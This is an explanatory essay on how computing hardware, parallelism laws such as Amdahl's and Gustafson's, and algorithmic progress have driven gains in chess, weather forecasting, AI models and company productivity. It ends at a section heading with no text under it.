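Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 has 200 times the performance of its P100 of 2016, at 5.5 times the price. Performance per dollar therefore rose roughly 37-fold over nine years, or 49% a year, the same rate as for recent purchases.

Nvidia counts 15.3 billion transistors in the P100 and 208 billion in the GB300, or 13.6 times as many. After accounting for the GB300's higher price, a dollar buys about 2.5 times as many transistors, and each transistor delivers about 15 times as much performance. Most of the gain per dollar therefore came from better use of transistors rather than cheaper ones. The 2.5-fold gain is still larger than we would expect from Shah's flat transistor costs, though the chip's price also covers memory, packaging and Nvidia's margin.

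The 200-fold gain in performance splits into three factors:

- **Smaller transistors, about 4.6-fold.** The P100 uses a 16-nanometre process and the GB300 a refined version of N5. WikiChip Fuse's imaginary chip shrinks by this factor between N16 and N5.
- **More silicon, about 3-fold.** The GB300 joins two very large chips in one package.
- **Better design, about 15-fold.** This is mostly specialised circuits, plus a somewhat faster clock. After the P100, Nvidia added tensor cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers with one instruction. They spend less of their energy and area on fetching instructions and moving data.

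Lower precision adds to this gain. Epoch AI scores a chip by multiplying its operations per second by the number of bits in the numbers it processes, so a chip that switches from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers and does four times as many operations gets the same score. The P100's fastest format has 16 bits and the GB300's has 4, so raw operations per second rose four times as much as the score, or about 800-fold.

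Smaller transistors can keep contributing, but slowly, and perhaps at a higher cost per transistor. Packages can keep growing rapidly for a few more years. TSMC plans a 40-reticle system for 2029, but that would already take up most of a wafer. Larger packages also cost more to make, so they raise performance per dollar much less than performance per package.

Lower precision is closer to its limit, because only two halvings remain between 4 bits and 1, and models lose accuracy when their numbers become too coarse. The remaining gains from specialisation are harder to judge. Designers can move matrix multiplication into dedicated circuits only once, but they could still tailor chips more closely to particular AI models or reduce the time spent waiting for memory. Growth of 49% a year for another decade would mean a 54-fold gain, most of which would have to come from design ideas that nobody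 has yet put into a product.

### Who gets left behind

Specialised chips only help people whose work suits them. In *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (2021), Neil Thompson and Svenja Spanuth argue that the move to such chips can reverse the "virtuous cycle" in which sales of better computers pay for the next round of improvements. When general-purpose processors improved quickly, few companies designed specialised chips, because ordinary processors would soon catch up. Now that progress is slow, a specialised chip keeps its lead for longer and is more likely to repay its design cost. But each large user who switches leaves less money for improving general-purpose processors, which then improve even more slowly.

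Users are left behind if their calculations are too irregular for specialised hardware or their market is too small to pay for a custom chip. A small research field with unusual software could have both problems.

AI spending partly offsets this. Bajarin argues that without AI, rising costs would have slowed the development of new nodes much more. Makers of phone and PC processors can use the nodes that AI customers help pay for. They can also divide a processor into several small chips and use the newest node only for the parts that benefit, as AMD and Intel do. But dividing a processor this way takes expensive packaging and engineering skill that smaller companies often lack. Bajarin expects the newest nodes to become a premium product that many markets can't afford.

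AI companies compete with everyone else for the factories that make memory. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips, and buyers have already claimed nearly all of the supply into 2028, according to Bajarin. These factories could otherwise make ordinary memory, so demand from AI companies tends to make phones and computers more expensive too.

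## Which work can be spread over many processors, and which cannot?

Several processors can share a task as long as each has work that doesn't depend on results the others are still computing. Most large tasks also include some steps that must run in order, and even a small share of these limits how much extra processors can speed up the whole task. Drawing a picture can be divided almost completely among processors, but a long simulation has to compute successive moments in order because each depends on the one before.

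### Amdahl's ceiling

Suppose a task takes 100 minutes on one processor. Five of those minutes are serial work, which only one processor can do, and the other 95 can be split evenly among any number of processors. With 100 processors, the parallel part takes 0.95 minutes, so the whole task takes 5.95 minutes and runs about 17 times as fast. The serial part takes five minutes however many processors are added, so the task can never run more than 20 times as fast.

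In general, let *s* be the serial share of the running time on one processor, and *N* the number of processors. The running time falls to *s* + (1 − *s*)/*N* of what it was, so

speed-up = 1 ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*)

This is Amdahl's law. As *N* grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/*s*. The formula overestimates the speed-up because it leaves out the time real processors spend exchanging data and waiting for the slowest one to finish.

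The law goes back to a short paper by Gene Amdahl of IBM, *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities* (1967), which contains no formula. Amdahl observed that about 40% of the instructions in real programs went on "data management housekeeping", which seemed to be sequential. He thought a specialised machine might halve that share, but was very unlikely to cut it by two-thirds. He therefore put the ceiling at five to seven times the speed of one processor, and concluded that effort spent on parallel machines was wasted unless serial speed rose by nearly as much.

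### Gustafson's larger problems

Two decades later, researchers at Sandia National Laboratories ran three scientific programs on a machine with 1,024 processors. The programs simulated stress in a beam, surface waves and an unstable fluid. Their serial shares were 0.4–0.8%, and Amdahl's formula limits such programs to a speed-up of roughly 110 to 200. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) reported speed-ups of 1,016 to 1,021. Newspaper stories suggested the result had disproved Amdahl's law, according to *Speeding Up Parallel Processing* (1988).

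The Sandia team's results were consistent with Amdahl's law because the team had made the problems larger. Gustafson argued that people who get a bigger computer rarely run the same problem in less time. They choose a finer grid or more time steps and let the program run for about as long as before. The parallel work grows with the problem, while serial work such as loading the program stays roughly constant.

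In the earlier example, the user would keep the 100 minutes and enlarge the task. The serial part still takes five minutes. In the other 95, the 100 processors do 9,500 minutes' worth of parallel work. One processor would need 9,505 minutes for all this, so the speed-up is 95. If *s′* is the serial share of the time on the parallel machine, Gustafson's law is

speed-up = *N* − (*N* − 1) × *s′*

| Processors | Same task, 5% serial (Amdahl) | Task enlarged to fill the same time (Gustafson) |
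|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 9.6 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 95 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 950 |
| Unlimited | 20 | no limit |

The two formulas are consistent. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* points out that Gustafson defined the serial share by the time on the parallel machine, whereas Amdahl used the time on one processor. The five serial minutes are 5% of the enlarged task's run on 100 processors, but only about 0.05% of the 9,505 minutes it would take on one. With that smaller share, Amdahl's formula also gives a speedup of 95.

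Amdahl's law is the right one to use when the task is fixed and someone is waiting for the result, such as a programmer rebuilding the same program after each small change. Gustafson's law suits a user who would rather have a more detailed answer than an earlier one. But Gustafson's speed-up measures the amount of work done, and an answer that took 95 times as much work may be only slightly better.

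### One fast processor or many slow ones

A processor that is *n* times as fast can always imitate *n* slow ones by doing a little of each one's work in turn. Ten knitters who each take 500 minutes to knit a sweater finish all ten sweaters at minute 500. One knitter who is ten times as fast also finishes the tenth sweater at minute 500, but finishes the first at minute 50 and the second at minute 100. Similarly, a single processor 100 times as fast would finish Gustafson's enlarged task in 95 minutes, five fewer than the 100 slow processors, because it also speeds up the serial part.

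In practice, the fast processor needs memory that can keep up with it, and switching between jobs takes some time. But these are engineering problems that don't depend on the task.

Work cannot be spread over many processors when each step needs the result of the one before. Cryptographers use this in time-lock puzzles. To open one, a computer must square a number many millions of times in a row, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by a fixed large number. Nobody knows a shortcut that works without that large number's prime factors, so a thousand computers open the puzzle hardly any sooner than one.

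Faster processors help with all work that is limited by computation, while additional processors help only with work that can be divided. In 1967, buyers could still choose between a faster processor and more processors. Amdahl cited data showing that a computer's performance rose with the square of its cost, so twice the money bought four times the speed. He estimated that two processors sharing a memory would take 2.2 times the hardware of one and deliver only 1.8 times the performance. Today even a large budget buys little extra serial speed, so the benefit of more hardware depends on how much of the work must be done serially.

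### What theory can and cannot rule out

Some tasks look serial only because the usual method is serial. One processor adds up a million numbers in 999,999 steps, each of which needs the previous total. But 500,000 processors can add the numbers in pairs, then add those sums in pairs, and so on, finishing in 20 rounds.

NC is the class of problems that many processors working in parallel can solve very fast. The running time may grow no faster than a fixed power of the logarithm of the input's size, and the number of processors no faster than a fixed power of the size itself. P is the class of problems that one processor can solve in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. Every problem in NC is also in P, because one processor can carry out the steps of many in turn. Nobody knows whether every problem in P is also in NC.

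The P-complete problems are the hardest in P to parallelise. One example is working out the output of a logic circuit for given inputs. The circuit consists of gates, each of which takes one or two yes-or-no values and produces another. A million gates arranged in 20 layers take 20 rounds, because processors can evaluate all the gates in a layer at once. If the gates form a single chain, the obvious method takes a million rounds.

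Theorists have proved that a very fast parallel method for evaluating all circuits would yield one for every problem in P. This is because a circuit can reproduce any program in P, with one layer of gates for each step the processor takes. The conjecture that no such method exists, written P ≠ NC, is still open after a year in which AI settled many old questions in the field. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science that OpenAI released in October, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, but none of the titles concerns P and NC.

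A long failure to find a parallel method is weak evidence that none exists. In bipartite matching, the task is to pair off two groups of *n* people, if possible, using a list of who would accept whom. Researchers in the 1980s found very fast parallel methods that relied on random choices (Aaronson, 2026, *Bipartite matching is in NC!*). The first method without randomness that met NC's limit on processors came only in June 2026, in *Bipartite Matching is in NC* (Chatterjee, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026).

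These classes are only a rough guide to real programs. A program for a P-complete problem may still run 100 times as fast on enough processors, since the conjecture rules out only the extreme speed-ups that NC requires, and only for the hardest inputs. Conversely, a method in NC may need far more processors than are available.

### How much speed software leaves unused

Even when work is easy to divide among processors, ordinary programs use little of the hardware they run on. *There's plenty of room at the Top*, a 2020 paper by Charles Leiserson of MIT and colleagues, argues this using the example of multiplying two large matrices (square tables of numbers). Rewriting a four-line Python program in C made it 47 times as fast, and full tuning made it 62,806 times as fast, according to Mytton's *Paper notes*.

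Tao Schardl, one of the paper's authors, teaches a more finely divided version of the example in *Revisiting Matrix Multiplication* (Schardl, 2023). The matrices have 4,096 rows and columns, and the computer has 18 cores. Lecture slides from FastCode (2024) give every stage:

| Stage | Running time (seconds) | Speed-up over Python |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 | 1 |
| Java | 2,387 | 9 |
| C | 1,156 | 18 |
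| Reorder the loops | 178 | 118 |
| Turn on the compiler's optimisations | 55 | 385 |
| Share the loops among the cores | 3.0 | 6,921 |
| Split the matrices into ever smaller blocks | 1.3 | 16,197 |
| Let the compiler use vector instructions | 0.70 | 30,272 |
| Choose vector instructions by hand | 0.39 | 53,292 |

Reordering the loops helps because the original program jumps 4,096 entries ahead in memory each time it reads a number from one of the matrices. The small blocks fit in the caches, and vector instructions do the same operation on several numbers at once.

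Sharing the loops among 18 cores accounts for a factor of 18 of the speedup. The remaining factor of about 3,000 comes from using each core better, which would have helped on a single-core machine too. The final program reaches 42% of the computer's theoretical peak, so further tuning could make it at most 2.4 times as fast.

The example overstates how much a typical program could gain. PyPy's *Repeating a Matrix Multiplication Benchmark* (2018) found an even larger gap between Python and C, but warns that Python is "completely unsuited" to this problem. Python programmers usually call a ready-made library for it, and Intel's takes 0.41 seconds, about as long as the last stage in the table. Still, Demmel's 2012 lecture *Single Processor Machines* put most applications below 10% of a machine's peak, and attributed most of the loss within each processor to the memory system.

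Programs also run more slowly when programmers build on general-purpose code instead of writing their own. MIT CSAIL's *If transistors can’t get smaller, then software developers have to get smarter* gives the example of a program that recognises only "yes" and "no" but is built on software that can recognise many words. If each shortcut is 80% as efficient as custom code, twenty of them make a program take nearly 90 times as long to run. Removing these shortcuts takes skilled work on one program at a time, and Leiserson and colleagues expect the gains to be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic".

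### What divides in practice

The easiest work to spread over many processors is "embarrassingly parallel", meaning that it splits into completely independent computations. TU Delft gives the example of Monte Carlo analysis, which repeats a calculation many times with different random inputs. Computer graphics was an early success for parallel hardware, because a program can compute the colour of each pixel largely independently of the others. Neural networks suit the same chips because they consist mostly of matrix multiplications. Multiplying two matrices of the size in Leiserson's example produces 16.8 million numbers, none of which depends on another. Running and training an AI model still involve some sequential steps, such as writing an answer one piece at a time.

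Simulations of weather, fluids or molecules can be split among processors by region of space, but the time steps must be computed in order. Each processor takes one block of the grid, computes the next time step, and swaps values with its neighbours before going on. Smaller blocks mean more swapping for the same amount of computing. A cube with 100 grid points on each side has about 60,000 of its million points, or 6%, on its faces. With 10 points on each side, nearly half are on the faces. Amdahl estimated that irregular shapes and uneven materials would slow a parallel machine by a further factor of three to ten.

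A finer grid also needs shorter time steps. Halving the spacing in three dimensions gives eight times as many points and twice as many steps. With eight times as many processors, each step takes about as long as before, so the run takes twice as long, and Gustafson's constant running time no longer holds. Users who want to simulate a longer period face a harder limit. A protein simulation typically advances about two femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second) per step, so one microsecond takes 500 million steps. At a thousandth of a second per step, the run takes nearly six days, and more processors help only if they shorten each step.

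When a large program is built, separate cores can compile separate source files at the same time. The linker, which joins the compiled files into one program, cannot finish until the last of them is ready. Newer linkers divide much of their work among cores, but after a small change to one file, a programmer may still wait mainly for that file to compile and the program to link.

How well a search can be divided among processors depends on whether early results make later work unnecessary. Guessing a password divides perfectly, because a wrong guess usually gives no information about the others. In chess, the results from the first line of play a program examines can let it skip most of the alternatives. With 30 possible moves in each position, looking six moves ahead means examining 729 million positions, but a program that happens to try the best moves first needs to examine only about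 54,000. If a thousand processors divided up all 729 million, each would examine 729,000, and they would finish later than one processor that tried the best moves first. Real chess programs share results between processors, which recovers part of the benefit, but the extra processors still examine some positions that a single processor would have skipped.

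## How much does a doubling of computing power improve results in practice?

In fields with long records, each doubling of computing power has tended to bring about the same gain, usually a modest one. For example, a doubling adds about 73 points to a chess program's rating and cuts the error in three-day temperature forecasts by about a tenth of a degree Fahrenheit. Steady progress has therefore required exponential growth in computing. But methods improved over the same decades, and some of the best ones only work well on powerful machines, so nobody can cleanly separate the effects of better hardware from those of better methods.

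### Five fields, one pattern

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected records of performance and computing power in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. For each field they fitted a line:

performance = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(computing power)

Here *b* is the gain from ten times as much computing power. A doubling gives about 30% of that gain, because log₁₀ 2 is about 0.30.

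| Field | Measure | Gain per tenfold increase | Gain per doubling | Variation explained | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | 242 points | 73 points | 88% | 31 |
| Go | Elo rating | 246 points | 74 points | 49% | 104 |
| Weather, 3–7 days ahead | Temperature error | 0.30–0.36°F | about 0.1°F | 73–94% | 18–22 |
| Protein folding | Match to the real shape, 0–100 | 6.7 points | 2 points | 87% | 5 |
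| Oil (BP) | Drilling success rate | 43 percentage points | 13 percentage points | 85% | 33 |

The chess records run from 1957 to 2019 and come from games against people until 2006 and the World Computer Chess Championship after that. Protein folding was the hardest field to measure. The team went through about 200 papers from a regular competition in predicting the shapes of proteins and found usable figures on computing power in only five. The oil data cover BP's exploratory offshore wells. The team excluded three other oil companies, two because they had too few data points and Chevron because its data looked unreliable.

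Equal gains per doubling make sense where each further step multiplies the work, as when a chess program looks one move further ahead or a weather model uses a finer grid. For decades, falling hardware prices made much of the extra computing affordable. If prices stopped falling, the cost of each further step would grow exponentially, and Thompson and colleagues expect that progress in many fields would slow.

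### Forty-five years of temperature forecasts

The US weather agency NOAA's average error in predicting temperatures three days ahead fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017. The fitted line for these forecasts is

error = 5.00 − 0.33 × log₁₀(billions of calculations per second)

NOAA's computing power grew by about 51% a year, which raised its base-10 logarithm by 0.18 a year. Over 45 years the logarithm rose by 8.1, a more than 100-million-fold increase in computing power. Multiplying 8.1 by 0.33 gives a predicted fall in the error of 2.7°F, very close to the actual 2.8°F. This match doesn't independently confirm the relationship, because the line comes from the same records.

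Removing another degree of error would take about a thousand times as much computing power. At 51% growth a year, NOAA would have that much in 17 years. If its budget stayed flat and price-performance grew by 30% a year, as it has for 32-bit calculations on GPUs, NOAA would need about 27 years.

### How much of the credit belongs to computing

Any two quantities that both rise for decades will correlate, whether or not one causes the other. Thompson and colleagues therefore also compared changes instead of levels, to see whether unusually large increases in computing power went with unusually large improvements. They found much weaker links. In chess, the estimated gain per tenfold increase in computing power was 242 points when they compared levels but 93 when they compared changes, and computing power explained only 3% of the variation in changes. In weather prediction, the effect was statistically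 significant only for three-day forecasts. This is a demanding test, because programmers may need years to make full use of a new machine.

The team's main argument for causation is that practitioners run experiments. For example, NOAA can let a forecast that has to finish in one hour run for two, to see whether twice the computing power would improve it. Owners have also paid hundreds of millions of dollars for larger machines, which they probably wouldn't have done if the machines made no difference.

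Such experiments show that computing helps, but the gain can be much smaller when the method stays the same. The protein-folding project Rosetta@home used extra computing to generate more candidate shapes for each protein. Ten times as much computing raised the score by only 0.3–0.8 points out of 100 in the paper's regression table, though the text gives 3–8%. If the table is right, most of the 6.7 points in the main comparison came from better methods. Two of the five data points are versions of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's AI system for predicting protein shapes.

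The oil figures have a different problem. The analysis implies that, with a fixed amount of computing, the drilling success rate fell by 14 percentage points a year as companies used up the easier sites. From 1999 to 2020 that would be a fall of about 290 points, while BP's 200,000-fold growth in computing power would have raised the rate by about 230. Neither effect is plausible for a rate that can only run from 0 to 100%, so the regression probably can't separate the effect of computing from the passage of time.

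In chess, algorithms and computing power improved together, so a regression on computing power alone attributes gains from both to computing power. The unexplained 12% therefore doesn't measure the contribution of better algorithms. Thompson and colleagues cite a calculation by Hippke that a modern chess program could have played at world champion Garry Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 computer. By comparison, Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions per second.

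### A general rule against runaway growth

Some people who doubt that AI could improve explosively have turned the pattern into a general rule called the curve of capability, which holds that in any field, each doubling of resources brings about the same increase in capability. Adding half a megabyte of memory to a home computer in the 1980s helped about as much as adding two gigabytes did twenty years later, because each addition doubled the total. A second day's work improves a program much more than a 366th. Progress from the first liquid-fuelled rockets to the Moon landings took successive order-of-magnitude increases in energy and labour.

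The human brain looks like an exception. It is only about three times the size of our ape ancestors' brains, yet people can do arithmetic and write laws. Defenders of the rule reply that apes already had excellent perception and motor control and lacked only symbolic thought, so filling that one gap produced a jump. They argue that AI has no comparable gap left, because researchers have worked on every promising approach. Bottlenecks would also slow an AI that improved itself, because speeding up a step that takes 5% of the time barely speeds up the whole, as Amdahl pointed out. On this view, self-improvement can sustain exponential growth, but it can't make each doubling arrive sooner than the last.

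The claim that no gap is left is the weak point, because nobody can list the methods that researchers have not yet thought of. Computer Go had such a gap. In the 1990s the strongest Go programs relied on hand-written knowledge of the game, and some of them played no better on a faster processor. From 2006, programmers used Monte Carlo tree search, in which the computer plays out many games from a position, partly at random, and favours the moves that win most often. A faster machine can play more of these trial games, so Go programs began to gain from extra computing much as chess programs did. The average of 246 points per tenfold increase covers both periods, which may be one reason computing explains only half of the variation in Go.

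The rule may still describe what usually happens once a field has a method that can use more computing, but it doesn't predict when such a method will appear.

### Equal amounts or equal percentages

"The same increase" can mean equal amounts or equal percentages. Suppose capability starts at 100. If each doubling of computing adds 10 points, ten doublings bring capability to 200 and fifty bring it to 600. If each doubling adds 10%, ten bring it to 259 and fifty to about 11,700. The argument against a runaway uses both meanings. Chess programs gain equal amounts, while in chip design, doublings of input are supposed to bring doublings of output.

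The historical records don't settle which meaning is right. Thompson and colleagues also fitted curves in which each doubling multiplies performance by a fixed factor. These curves explain more of the variation than the straight line does in Go (63% versus 49%) but less in chess (80% versus 88%), though the percentages are only roughly comparable because the curves predict the logarithm of performance. The factor is about 1.035 in both games, and with growth that slow, the curves and straight lines look much alike over the range observed so far.

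Chess ratings can support either description, because Elo is itself a logarithmic scale. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, counting a draw as half a win, and in general

odds = 10^(rating difference ÷ 400)

Chess programs gained an average of 37.6 Elo points a year, which is linear growth. This raised their odds against an opponent of fixed strength by about 24% a year, which is exponential growth. Ten times as much computing power adds 242 points, which multiplies the odds by four. The finding that exponential growth in computing brought only linear gains therefore holds for chess only if gains are measured in points rather than odds.

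Scales with a maximum raise another difficulty. AlphaFold's second version already scored 92 out of 100, so further tenfold increases in computing power could not keep adding 6.7 points each. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) measure language models' test results by the logarithm of the odds of a right answer, which has no maximum. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, ten times as much training computation raises this by 0.79, which multiplies the odds by 2.2. With successive tenfold increases, a model that scored 50% would improve to 69%, then 83%, then 91%. The gains shrink in percentage points although each is the same in log-odds, and neither scale measures how useful the model is. For a user who has to check every answer, the last step could be worth the most, because it cuts the errors nearly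 in half.

### Old programs on new machines

A more direct way to compare hardware with algorithms is to run old algorithms on new computers and new algorithms on old ones. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) did this in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*. Satisfiability (SAT) problems ask whether any combination of yes-or-no values makes a logical formula true, and engineers use SAT solvers to check chips and software for errors. The team ran three solvers from 1996–2003 and three from 2016–2019 on both a 1999 computer and a 2019 computer, allowing up to 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. The table shows how many problems the best solver of each generation solved.

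| | Best old solver | Best new solver |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 computer | 73 | 106 |
| 2019 computer | 93 | 195 |

New software on the old machine did slightly better than old software on the new machine, so Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware. New hardware alone raised the number of problems solved by 20 and new software alone raised it by 33, but together they raised it by 122. Hardware accounts for 20 of the 122 if we count it first and 89 if we count it last, and neither order is more correct.

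The oldest solver, Grasp, solved 73 problems on the old computer and only 76 on the new one, so like the early Go programs it gained little from more speed. The exact numbers depend on the time limit and on the choice of problems, which excluded any that were trivial for the new solvers or far too hard for the old ones.

Linear programming gives a similar result. It finds the best plan within given limits, such as the cheapest delivery schedule. Mixed-integer programming is a harder version in which some quantities must be whole numbers. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) found that hardware became about 20 times as fast over the period, while algorithms improved about 9-fold for linear programs and 50-fold for mixed-integer ones. These are averages, and the gains varied widely between problems. The averages also understate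 algorithmic progress, because modern solvers can finish in seconds many problems that the old ones could not solve in any reasonable time.

Longer records show much larger gains. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) reports that, with hardware held fixed, commercial solvers for mixed-integer problems doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years, a speedup of about 700,000-fold. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) reports a 780,000-fold speedup from algorithms between 1991 and 2015 and a 570,000-fold speedup from hardware, and multiplies them to get a 450-billion-fold speedup. The hardware figure is far too large for a single processor and probably reflects the growth of supercomputers, so multiplying the two figures assumes that a solver can use a whole supercomputer efficiently.

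Solvers for these problems are valuable products, and many people have worked on them, so they may have improved unusually fast. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) summarises a wider survey, in which only 30–43% of algorithms improved faster than hardware on inputs of a million items.

### Hardware, budgets and algorithms in AI

Developers of large AI models have benefited simultaneously from cheaper hardware, bigger budgets and better algorithms. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates the yearly factors at about 1.5, 2.5 and 3 respectively, which multiply to about 11. On a logarithmic scale, cheaper hardware accounts for 17% of that growth, bigger budgets for 38% and better algorithms for 45%.

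The factor for algorithms, which measures how fast the computation needed for a fixed level of performance falls, is the least certain. *Algorithmic progress in language models* uses 231 models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the computation needed halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports. That is a factor of about 2.7 a year. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates ranging from 3 to 60.

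Computing power matters more for the best models than for the rest. Mertens and colleagues analysed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and attributed 80–90% of performance at the frontier to training computation. The computation used to train the top-scoring model grew nearly 5,000-fold, while algorithmic progress shared across the industry was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in computation. Algorithms contributed much more below the frontier, where the computation that major developers needed for a modest score of 15% fell 50-fold.

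The 5,000-fold figure probably overstates growth at the frontier, because the comparison starts from Meta's Llama 2 70B, although OpenAI had released the stronger GPT-4 in March 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts growth in training computation for the largest models at about 5-fold a year, or 25-fold over two years. With a 7.5-fold gain from algorithms, computing would account for about 60% of the combined growth.

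### Methods that pay off only at scale

All these splits assume that a better algorithm saves the same share of computation for everyone. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small versions of two kinds of language model. LSTMs, a leading design before 2017, read a text one word at a time. Transformers, which replaced them, can process all the words of a training passage at once. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a low standard of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one.

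The advantage grows because the transformer's errors fall faster as computation increases. Suppose that, above some minimum that neither design can beat, the error of each falls as a power of the computation *C*:

LSTM error = *A* × *C*^(−*p*), transformer error = *B* × *C*^(−*q*), with *q* larger than *p*

Setting the two errors equal shows that the transformer's saving grows in proportion to *C*^(1 − *p*/*q*). Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the saving rises by 63% a year when training computation grows 4.1-fold a year. The exponent is therefore about 0.35, so each tenfold increase in computation multiplies the saving by about 2.2.

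For models as large as the notable ones of 2023, the team could account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency from algorithmic advances since 2012. At roughly a millionth of that scale, the gain was about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain Moore's law would bring in ten years. Algorithms therefore improved much faster than hardware for large developers, and possibly more slowly for small ones.

If computing power had stopped growing in 2012, the transformer would have been a modest improvement, and researchers testing it on small models might have passed it over. A historical trend in algorithmic efficiency therefore includes gains that required more hardware and bigger budgets. Extending that trend into a future in which computing power stops growing would be risky.

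The measured rate also depends on the algorithm chosen for comparison. A mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each word, needs about half the computation of an ordinary transformer at any scale. Across a series of ever larger models of this type, efficiency grows by 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but not at all compared with ordinary transformers.

The large-scale figures are extrapolated from scaling experiments in which the biggest transformer had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns), and a small error in the exponents would change them a lot. Better-tuned LSTMs might also have narrowed the gap. But the comparison includes only the number of calculations, not the time a transformer saves by working on many words in parallel. With serial speed growing slowly, that time saving may have been as important as the saving in computation.

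### What an AI answer costs

Better algorithms also make finished models cheaper to use. Developers charge by the token, a short piece of text. A million tokens cost $60 with GPT-3 in June 2020 and $0.10 with the much more capable Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025, according to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026). Estimates that try to hold quality fixed disagree widely:

| Source | What it tracks | Period | Price falls each year by a factor of |
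|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Cost of completing tasks | since 2023 | 13 |
| *The Price of Progress* | Lowest cost of a given benchmark score | 2024–2025 | 5–10 |
| *The Price of Intelligence* | Price per token across the market, adjusted for quality | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7 |

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) gives the middle estimate. On a test of graduate-level science questions, the price of reaching a given score fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. To isolate the effect of better algorithms, the team looked only at models that anyone can download and run, where competition keeps profit margins low, and adjusted for falling hardware prices. By this estimate, better algorithms cut prices about 3-fold a year, while cheaper hardware cut them only about 1.3-fold.

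Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimates a much smaller fall, about 40% a year, partly because his index covers the whole market instead of only the cheapest models. The 95% interval runs from 10% to 59%, and he found no fall between January and July 2026. His result also depends on how far apart the models score on his capability scale. Removing six tests whose questions may have leaked into training data barely changed the models' ranking, but it roughly halved the estimated rate of decline under two of his three statistical treatments.

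Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found that the cost of running a whole benchmark with the best models stayed flat or rose despite these falling prices, because newer models are larger and reason longer before answering. Users could get last year's quality for much less, but those who wanted the best results spent the savings on more computing.

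## Has cheaper computing made the economy and research more productive?

Cheaper computing has made companies and laboratories more productive, but by much less than computers have improved. Most companies spend only a small share of their budget on computing, and most scientists still have to test their ideas in the physical world. Productivity growth slowed in nearly all rich countries around the time serial speed stalled, but the stall probably explains only a small part of that slowdown.

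### Swedish companies and the switch to multicore

The most direct test comes from Neil Thompson's *The Economic Impact of Moore's Law: Evidence from When It Faltered* (2017). In 2002 Intel still expected to reach clock speeds of 10 gigahertz, so its switch to chips with several cores surprised software makers. Because the switch was outside companies' control, Thompson treated it as a natural experiment and compared companies by the kind of software they had. Those whose programs could already share work among cores kept gaining from new chips, while those with single-threaded programs gained much less.

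Thompson, in *Moore’s Law goes Multicore*, an earlier draft of the paper, combined three sets of data. A market research firm had asked 6,600 Swedish workplaces what kinds of software they used between 2001 and 2007. Thompson then asked about 300 computer scientists how parallel each kind of software was in practice, and about a fifth of them replied. They rated accounting and antivirus programs as more parallel, and web browsers and compilers as less. A workplace's score was the plain average for its software. Finally, company accounts gave total factor productivity, which measures how much a company produces from all its inputs together:

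total factor productivity = sales ÷ (labour^*a* × capital^*b* × materials^*c*)

Here *a*, *b* and *c* are the shares of each input in the company's costs.

Thompson subtracted each company's productivity growth in 2002–2003 from its growth in 2005–2007 and checked whether the change was larger where the software was more parallel. This removes the effect of any fixed difference between companies, such as better managers. One standard deviation more parallelism (roughly the gap between an average workplace and one more parallel than five-sixths of the others) was associated with 0.75 percentage points more productivity growth a year. Between 2001 and 2007, productivity grew 2.5 percentage points more in the most parallel third of companies than in the least parallel third, and the whole gap opened after multicore chips arrived in 2005. Thompson found no effect when he ran the same test on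 2002–2003, before the switch to multicore.

Companies had little time to choose their software with multicore chips in mind. Wall Street traders who wanted a more parallel version of Excel had to wait for Office 2007, and the film studio DreamWorks only began rewriting its animation code in 2008. This makes it less likely that well-run companies picked parallel software and then grew faster for other reasons.

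The measure of parallelism is the weakest part of the design. It rests on about 60 replies from computer scientists, and fewer for some kinds of software. They rated the software in use at the time of the survey because, in a pilot, they could not remember how parallel software had been in 2004. The score also gives all of a company's programs equal weight, regardless of how much the company uses them. Only about 35% of the sample had complete enough accounts for the full analysis. Some kinds of software may also have become more valuable around 2005 for reasons unrelated to cores. Thompson's controls for industry trends would account for this only if it affected all firms in an industry equally.

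The study compares companies with one another, so it can't measure how much the stall hurt the average company. Even companies with single-threaded software benefited from larger caches and other improvements, so Thompson regards his estimate as a lower bound on the value of Moore's law. MIT's short summary of the final paper, *The Economic Impact of Moore's Law* (2023), gives no numbers but reports the same conclusion, that companies whose software was ill-suited to later chips gained much less from them.

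### Computers everywhere except in the statistics

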